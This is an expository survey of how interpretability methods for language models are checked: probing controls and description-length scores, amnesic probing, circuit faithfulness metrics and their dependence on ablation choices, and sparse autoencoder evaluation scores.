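Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how many bits it takes to send the tags to someone who has only the activations. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, a tag to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. A tag with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and a tag with a probability of 99% takes about a hundredth of a bit. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to get it to him.

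One way to do the accounting, the variational code, puts a price on the probe's weights and adds it to the cost of the tags. The other, the online code, avoids sending the weights at all. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible tags. She and Bob both train the same probe on them, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. With $S$ blocks, $B_1$ to $B_S$, the total is

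$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_s} -\log_2 q_s(\text{tag}_j \mid h_j)$$

where $n_1$ is the number of tags in the first block, $h_j$ is the activation of word $j$ and $q_s$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_s$. The total is small if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples. Researchers had been shrinking their probes or their training sets by hand to separate real structure from memorization, and description length builds both ideas into the score.

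Voita and Titov reran the control-task experiment on ELMo. At the bottom layer, which has word vectors without context, an MLP probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on control tags, so its accuracy was higher on the meaningless task. The variational code took 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the control tags, and the online code took 173 and 302. Across ten probe designs, the comparison was wrong in eight when based on accuracy and in none when based on description length. The variational method also prunes units the probe doesn't need, which left hidden layers of 33 and 49 units for the real task and 214 and 137 for the control task.

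Description length also separated trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy did. On parts of speech, a probe was 97.8% accurate on the first layer of a trained ELMo and 95.7% accurate on that of a version with random weights above the word vectors, but the code was 209 kilobits long for the trained network and 273 for the random one. But for coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code at the second layer was slightly shorter for the random network, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8, while the online code was shorter for the trained one.

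A related proposal, *Pareto Probing* (2020), measured a probe's accuracy and complexity separately and reported the trade-off between them, on the grounds that a researcher can game either one alone. All these scores still depend on which kinds of probe a researcher considers, because a pattern that is simple for one kind may be complicated for another.

### Two controls that disagreed

By 2022 a researcher could check a probe with control tasks or by trying it on a random network, and it was natural to assume that the two checks would agree. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where they didn't. Their method has no separate classifier. They trained a prefix, a series of up to 200 vectors placed before the sentence, that leads GPT-2 itself to output the right label as its next token. They compared it with an MLP and a linear probe on part-of-speech tagging:

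| Method | Trained GPT-2 (%) | Random GPT-2 (%) | Control task, trained GPT-2 (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 40.8 |

On the random network, prompting did barely better than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that prompting learns almost nothing by itself. It is the best of the three by that test but the worst by selectivity.

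To find out why, Li and colleagues ran the control task on the random network. Accuracy fell to 7.7% for prompting, 45.7% for the MLP and 35.8% for the linear probe. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, although control tasks are supposed to measure only the probe. No model could have learned the arbitrary labels, but a probe has to identify a word before it can assign the word's label, and a trained GPT-2 makes words much easier to identify. Hewitt and Liang's results also suggest that the model matters, since the linear probe's control accuracy was about six points lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first.

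The random-network test isn't necessarily the right one. Prompting works by steering the model's own mechanisms, and a random network has no working mechanisms to steer, so a low score there may mean only that the method can't work on such a network. Li and colleagues left open why prompting does so badly on the random network and so well on the trained one.

The choice of method also changed where information seemed to be. Of five linguistic properties, part of speech appeared earliest in GPT-2's layers with the MLP probe and latest with prompting. The MLP estimate came from learned layer weights and the prompting estimate from surviving attention heads, but a reader who saw only one of them would not know that the result depended on the method.

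### Information a model has but doesn't need

Even if a probe passes every check and the activation does encode a property in a simple form, the model may not use that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by making a property useless during training. They trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task.

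Probes read tense from these networks just as well as from networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data. For one of the LSTMs the accuracies were 82.8% and 82.9%, where guessing gives 50%. The probes can't have reached these accuracies by memorizing words, because the words that reveal the tense were different in the training and test sets.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. Probing accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when the same kind of LSTM started with random vectors and was trained on ordinary data. In another experiment, which used synthetic data, probes detected a property in the networks with accuracy well above chance even when that property was random noise unrelated to the networks' task.

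The tense filter's labels matched the benchmark's only 89% of the time, so some other tenses probably got into the training data. The networks were also small and older than transformers. Still, the near-identical scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that a probe reveals what a task requires.

### Removing a property to see whether it matters

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the question of use into an experiment. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, it should predict worse once they are gone from its activations. To remove a property they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

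1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Delete from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and delete its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no more than about one point better than always guessing the most common label.

They then passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. Any damage to an activation might make BERT's predictions less accurate, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

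| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

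In the last two rows, a probe can tell where phrases begin and end far better than guessing (about 59%), yet deleting that information did no harm. Deleting information about coarse parts of speech did a lot of damage, while random deletion did little, which is good evidence that BERT uses that information. The dependency result is much weaker evidence, because randomly deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations was almost as destructive as deleting the dependency information.

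Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (p = 0.871), but with only six properties, they could have detected only a very strong one. Phrase boundaries are better evidence that probe accuracy doesn't predict the effect of removal, though that result comes from runs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered its score by one or two points, and the middle layers relied on them more than the last layer did.

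"Amnesic Probing" included another check, also called selectivity, though it is unrelated to control tasks. The check gave the model back the correct labels for the deleted property, retrained its final step and measured whether accuracy recovered. It did for most properties, so the missing labels could explain the damage. With dependency labels, accuracy reached only 73.8%, which suggests that the deletion had also removed other information.

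### Did the removal work?

Amnesic probing needs to delete the property and little else, and INLP has trouble doing either. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a one-step calculation that makes a property unreadable to any linear probe. For a set of 18 part-of-speech tags, it deleted only 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted hundreds, and after 20 rounds of INLP a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that when researchers gave models the correct labels back, the models recovered better after LEACE, or a similar method called mean projection, than after INLP.

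The LEACE experiments supported one of the original findings. Elazar and colleagues had found that removing coarse parts of speech hurt performance most at layer 11, although probes could read them at every layer. The LEACE results also pointed to layer 11, while linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers, so the layer where a property is easiest to read is evidently a poor guide to where it matters.

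Many researchers use a quicker version of the test, in which they delete only the direction a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that this usually removes no information. Suppose an activation contains the same value twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second copy. The model's performance collapses if it happens to use the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs $y$.

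Jiang tested this on small networks that tracked running states, such as how many brackets are open. After one direction was deleted, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Deleting directions until no linear probe could read the state reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 0.03. With single deletions, the models had appeared not to use some of these representations.

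All of these methods remove only what a linear probe can read. If the model also stores the information in a more complicated form, it can still use that copy after the removal. Unchanged performance is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information than a drop in performance is that it does.

### Checks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use control tasks despite the arguments against them. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the way to tell whether a probe's success reflects the representation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses the original design, which assigns one random label to each distinct word, for linear probes on two Pythia language models. It also extends the design to probes that predict a number instead of a category. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports lower accuracy on control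 tasks than on real ones for all five of its tasks.

A simpler check is to shuffle the labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to sort retrieved evidence into three classes. The probes scored between 69% and 91% with real labels and 33%, which is chance, with shuffled ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the probes weren't just separating arbitrary classes. But shuffled labels follow no rule, so even a probe that could memorize a huge number of examples would score at chance on new ones. The check can expose a leak between training and test data, but it can't detect the kind of memorization that worried Hewitt and Liang, whose labels were random but consistent.

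The information-theoretic score is also still used. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports both selectivity and a lower bound on mutual information. But its control labels are random for each question, so its selectivity should be close to accuracy minus chance.

Other recent checks address other rival explanations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary use. It reports scores of at least 0.7 for trained probes and about 0.5, no better than guessing, for random directions. This rules out the possibility that any direction would work, but the probe could still be detecting some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their style. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) partly addresses that problem. It shuffles the labels and also compares its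 probes with classifiers given only features of the wording.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted control tasks to a new source of error. They had two models reason step by step, then patched activations from the reasoning into runs where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the patch produced the right answer and trained linear probes to predict the label. Across 25 tasks, the probes' scores averaged 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 0.5 is guessing.

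Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by identifying an activation's position. One control therefore gave all activations at the same position the same random label, much as a 2019 control had done for all occurrences of a word. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the first control by about 0.2 on average and the second by more than 0.26. The researchers also kept all activations from the same question together in either the training set or the test set.

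They then intervened using the averages of the successful and failed activations instead of the probe's weights, which pointed in a rather different direction. Turning Llama's last activation towards a direction built separately for each question raised the model's accuracy from 46% to 85%, but building that direction requires knowing the right answer. A single direction averaged over each task left accuracy at 46%, even though a single probe per task could distinguish successful from failed activations.

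## How circuits are scored for faithfulness

Faithfulness became the usual test of a circuit. Researchers switch off every part of the model outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. They need this test because, although mechanistic interpretability set out to reverse engineer networks the way programmers reverse engineer compiled programs, its results can't be run. A circuit is usually written up as a diagram of attention heads with a few sentences about what each one does, so researchers can't check it as a programmer would, by compiling the reconstructed source code and seeing whether it does the same thing as the original program.

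### The indirect object circuit

The best-studied circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They asked how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

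A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then turns these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The measure leaves out every other word, though, and the right name's probability averaged only 49%.

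The circuit they found contains 26 attention heads. Its main heads carry out three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two other groups were unexpected. Negative name movers push the output away from the right name. Backup name movers normally contribute little, but they take over when the main name movers are switched off. When the researchers switched off all three main ones, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

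Ablating a component, or switching it off, means replacing its activation with something that lacks the relevant information. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that mention three unrelated names. The average preserves what those sentences share, such as their grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but not which name occurs twice. The researchers left all the MLPs running. In a separate test, ablating every MLP after the first layer reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the circuit's score depends on many components outside the circuit.

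### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues wrote that explanations of model behaviour "can easily be misleading or non-rigorous", and they set three criteria for their own. Call the full model $M$, the circuit $C$, and the average logit difference $F$. Faithfulness compares the circuit alone with the full model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

That gap is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

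A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical circuits for a task and needs only one of them. Either one alone passes the faithfulness test. Completeness is meant to catch this by removing a set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model, and checking that they still behave alike:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

The gap between the circuit and the model should be small for every possible set of heads $K$, but 26 heads have far too many subsets to test. The researchers tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. Then they searched for larger gaps by adding one head at a time to $K$, and found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell what the circuit lacked.

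Minimality asks whether each head $v$ in the circuit is needed. It may appear useless while a backup can replace it, so the test first removes a suitable set $K$ and then measures the effect of removing $v$ as well:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Here are three examples, in which head 9.6, say, would be head 6 in layer 9:

| Head | Removed first | Before | After | Change as share of 3.56 |
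|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, name mover | Nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 8.10, S-inhibition | The other three S-inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 9.0, backup name mover | The other name movers and the negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Every head changed the result by at least 1%, which is a low threshold. The first row also implies that the whole circuit has a logit difference of 2.62, or 74% of the model's performance, whereas a gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the model implies 3.10, or 87%.

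The researchers compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no backup or negative heads. The simpler circuit's gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness alone. Tests on random sets and whole classes of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the search for bad cases found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

### Enough for the task, or what the model uses?

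A score of 87% bears directly only on whether the 26 heads are sufficient for the task when the other heads supply their average output. It doesn't directly test whether the intact model finds the name this way, because researchers measure the circuit after replacing the output of most heads. This matters because some heads, such as the backup name movers, do a different job once others are off.

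Wang and colleagues ran one experiment on the intact model. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about the gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model then favoured the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, whose name was already repeated, the figure was 0.4%. This is better evidence about what the model uses than the 87% figure, because nobody altered the model's activations. However, it supports only the general idea of duplicate detection, and the researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

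### From a test to a target

Finding a circuit by hand is slow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. They treated GPT-2 small as a graph in which about 32,000 edges carry the output of one component to the input of a later one. ACDC starts with the whole graph, works backwards from the output and tests each edge in turn:

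1. Replace what the edge carries with the activation from a corrupted prompt, one in which the task doesn't arise.
2. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
3. Remove the edge for good if the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, and put it back otherwise.

If $G$ is the full graph, $H$ the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ the circuit without the edge, the rule for removal is

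$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

ACDC kept 68 edges in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a later year. All 68 belonged to a circuit that researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

ACDC uses faithfulness to choose which edges to keep, so a high final score partly shows that the search worked and is weaker evidence that the explanation is right. The choice of score also affects what the search can find. Negative name movers lower the logit difference, so ACDC missed them when it selected edges to preserve that difference. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

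Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC against circuits that researchers had found by hand, but warned that these circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. As a control, they also ran ACDC and the other search methods on "reset" networks, much as probing researchers had tried their probes on untrained networks. Every method did better on the trained network, but two methods other than ACDC also had some success on the reset one, which suggests that those two can find circuits that don't exist.

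Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, made faithfulness a training reward. A program learned by trial and error to remove edges from GPT-2 small, with a reward for small circuits and a heavy penalty for letting faithfulness drop below a target. The score was

$$f = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}}{\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}}$$

where $\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence with every edge cut, so 1 is a perfect match. Khadka compared the result with ACDC and a method that ranks edges by estimated importance. For IOI, ACDC returned 211 edges, the ranking method 1,000 and the trained program 1,123, with scores of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.96. All three circuits may be sufficient for the task, but they can't all be an exact account of the edges the model uses. Recalling a country's capital, the task most like the Space Needle example, was harder. ACDC's best score there was 0.72.

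A program trained on a score may learn to exploit it, so Khadka added three checks: recovery, necessity and specificity. To check recovery, the researcher counts how many of the components named in earlier studies are in the circuit. To check necessity, they cut the circuit out of the full model and see whether the behaviour collapses. To check specificity (a term with a different meaning in model editing), they keep a random set of the same number of edges instead of the circuit. On seven behaviours that the program hadn't been trained on, the model without the circuit scored between −0.05 and 0.04, and the random sets scored 0.00.

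A circuit can be faithful even if the model could do the task just as well without it. The necessity check rules this out by cutting the circuit's edges. But these circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, and cutting them all would break the behaviour even if most were irrelevant. The specificity check rules out the possibility that any few hundred edges would be enough. It is easy to pass, since edges chosen at random rarely form a working path from the prompt to the output.

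### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared how seven earlier studies had ablated parts of a model and found that no two used the same method. The studies differed in how finely they divided the model, whether they replaced whole components or single edges, what they used as replacements, and at which tokens. They also differed in whether they destroyed the signal in a normal run or restored it in a corrupted one, and whether they intervened on the circuit or on everything outside it.

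Miller and colleagues then rescored the IOI circuit by the share of the model's logit difference that it recovers, which Wang and colleagues had put at 87%:

- Replacing edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
- Using activations from another prompt instead of averages generally lowered it.
- Replacing activations at every token, and not just at those outside the circuit's specified positions, lowered it.
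- Averaging over more sentences to get the replacement values raised it.
- Working out a percentage for each prompt and then averaging, instead of averaging first, raised it.

Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and others scored below 0%, meaning it favours the wrong name. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, which uses edges and specific token positions, had a median well above 100%. Across prompts, the middle half of scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

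To find out which ablation was right, Miller and colleagues used networks that Tracr had compiled from known programs. One of them computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". An edge in this network gives an attention head no usable information except each token's position. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt does no harm, because the positions are the same in every prompt. Replacing it with zeros removes the position information, and the computation fails. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching from another prompt.

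Conmy and colleagues had searched this network by patching but counted the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, so ACDC and two other methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the correct answer, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Researchers can therefore use models with known circuits to tell a bad search from an inconsistent test. But even when they know the whole program, they must say what the task includes before they can determine which circuit is correct. For IOI, the circuit must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all if the other activations are set to zero, but not if they are replaced with averages. A common protocol, such as the one the MIB benchmark introduced in 2025, makes scores easier to compare, but researchers still have to choose what the task includes.

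### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether only one explanation would pass a fixed test, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They ran each possible circuit in this network by itself, and 85 reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For each of those 85, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates that fit the activations, and found 535.8 on average.

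They also worked in the other direction, writing down two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could implement each one's intermediate steps. A match passed only if the algorithm and the network gave the same output when they changed a step in one and the corresponding activations in the other. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Together, the two approaches produced more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

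The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, with the median number of circuit-based explanations rising from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which gives some hope for models that perform many tasks. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

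XOR has only four input combinations, so many circuits can easily get all of them right. None of these networks was a transformer, either. Still, the result shows that passing the usual tests doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, and choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow the options to one.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This view defends the claim that a circuit is sufficient well, since several circuits can be sufficient, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which one the model uses.

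### Seven choices at once

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (August 2026) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about IOI in GPT-2 small. The question was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems generally work, since a circuit might supply part of that account. Mahale varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation, the source of the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 returned a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement such as "late layers, sparse".

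Two randomly chosen combinations of the seven choices led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers (41.1%), and the next most common to a few components in late layers (28.5%). The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, measured as the edges they shared divided by all the edges in either. Even when two combinations used the same metric, which was the most influential choice, they led to different statements 59.4% of the time.

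Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, and a 10-edge circuit entirely inside a 10,000-edge one overlaps with it by only 0.1%. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, disagreement fell sharply, but 27.1% of the pairs still differed on whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers.

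Mahale also compared the circuits with random sets of edges. When all sizes were pooled, the random sets appeared more consistent, because any large random set touches nearly every part of the model and produces the same statement. When Mahale held size fixed and used the original statements, the discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. A random baseline of matching size can therefore show that circuit discovery picks up real information about the model, but not that the information is reliable enough to file with a regulator.

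The baseline also weakens a piece of evidence in *MechRL*. Khadka reports that the discovered circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had named for six behaviours, and takes this as a sign that the circuits capture the real mechanism. But 1,000 edges drawn at random touch all 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, so circuits with hundreds of edges would contain most of the named components even if their edges were chosen at random.

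The different circuits aren't interchangeable routes to the same behaviour. Mahale checked which prompts each circuit got right and found that two circuits agreed barely more than chance would predict given their accuracy (a kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study has one author and covers one model and one task, and a planned replication on a second model has not yet been run.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

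These problems would matter less if faithfulness still ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with pairs of same-sized circuits. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts, then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 new prompts. For the task about years, they instead measured how often the circuit's answer was correct. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

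The circuits came from ACDC, from EAP and EAP-IG, which estimate the importance of edges from gradients, and from Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep. The results are for four tasks with published circuits, including IOI. The loss is how many percentage points worse the favoured circuit was, averaged over misranked pairs.

| Search method | Misranked, patching from other prompts (%) | Loss | Misranked, zero ablation (%) | Loss |
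|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 1.8 | 44.1 | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 1.1 | 37.6 | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 0.9 | 39.9 | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 2.0 | 42.9 | 11.8 |

Patching is much easier to defend than zero ablation. With patching, the score ranks circuits in the wrong order fairly often, but usually when they are nearly equally good. Some disagreement with the behavioural test is also expected, because the KL divergence compares all the output probabilities while the test checks only the answer.

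The contrast is clearer in models whose circuits are known. In one InterpBench model, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered copies of the same size. Patching misranked 1.1% of these pairs and zero ablation 71.7%, with an average loss of 61 points. In all ten InterpBench models they used, the known circuit gave the model's answer at least 97% of the time, which suggests that the behavioural test is sound. The published IOI circuit did so 99% of the time, but a published circuit for completing Python documentation did so only 34% of the time.

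The researchers ran the behavioural test with activations patched in from other prompts, so it shows only how well a circuit reproduces the model's answers under that intervention. They acknowledge that a circuit can do this without being the mechanism the model uses. Their result therefore challenges the more modest claim that faithfulness can identify which of two circuits is better at the task.

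Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacements caused the misrankings. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and an ablation replaces these with unusual ones, so a circuit might score well because it tolerates the replacements. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections for each pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

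This is good evidence that unusual inputs contributed to those errors. But all 100 pairs were already misranked, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same treatment would make a correct ranking wrong. It also doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself.

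## How sparse autoencoders are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two basic scores, which measure how few dictionary entries it uses to rebuild an activation and how closely the result matches the original. Researchers settled on these because nobody knows which features a language model has. Studies in 2025 and 2026 tested whether SAEs that score well have found real features, and whether newer scores measure this better.

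### From neurons to features

A circuit that passes every faithfulness test is still a list of attention heads and MLPs, and researchers have to explain what each one contributes. Neurons are smaller units, each producing a single number in an activation, but many respond to several unrelated things. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, one neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

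*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) discusses superposition as a possible reason. A model may learn more features than a layer has dimensions. It would then have to represent each feature as a direction across many neurons, and each neuron would take part in many features. Few features are active at once (a sentence about the Space Needle doesn't need the ones for Korean grammar), so they needn't interfere much.

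If that is right, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used an SAE to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

### The training loss and the two scores

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard design. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list $h$, and a decoder turns $h$ into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

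$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_D$ is one direction in the dictionary. The matching number in $h$, called a latent, sets how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term of the training loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the latents and multiplies the total by $\lambda$, which pushes most of them to zero. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each token, BatchTopK applies that limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a latent is set to zero. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activation by itself.

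The two basic scores correspond to the two terms of the loss. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0.

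Suppose that activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The model produces the activation (1, 2) by combining 1 unit of the first direction with 2 of the second. The SAE could reconstruct it exactly with those two latents, or it could use 2.2 units of the third direction, which gives (1.32, 1.76) and a squared error of 0.16. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the true combination has a loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.90 and the single latent has a loss of 0.16 + 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.82, so the loss favours the wrong answer.

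The scores favour it too. It uses one latent for each activation, so L0 is 1. The average activation is (2, 3), and each activation is at a squared distance of 2 from it. The average error is 0.08, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.08/2 = 96%. Despite these excellent scores, the SAE gets the ingredients wrong for half the activations.

### Why these scores became the target, and what SAEBench added

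Both scores are easy to compute and need no labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes them as basic checks of necessary conditions, because an SAE that can't rebuild activations can't be a good decomposition of them, and one that uses too many latents at once is hard to inspect. According to Karvonen and colleagues, they became the default target for new designs partly because each alternative covered only one aspect of quality. Optimizing them had also worked up to a point, producing latents that people could interpret.

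Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme case in which both scores fail. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could store every activation as its own entry, which would give it an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction but explain nothing about the model. Absorption is a more realistic failure. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE can activate one latent on pigs instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" rather than "pig" and "mammal". A researcher who labels the second latent "mammal" will then be puzzled that it doesn't activate on pigs.

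SAEBench has eight tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a language model can describe a latent and use the description to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | The accuracy of a probe that sees only the few latents most related to a concept |
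| Absorption | How far other latents take over part of a concept from its main latent |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and leaves other knowledge alone |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one fact about a city, such as its country, but not others |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting latents stops a biased probe from relying on, say, gender to predict profession |
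| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms that class's probe and spares the others |

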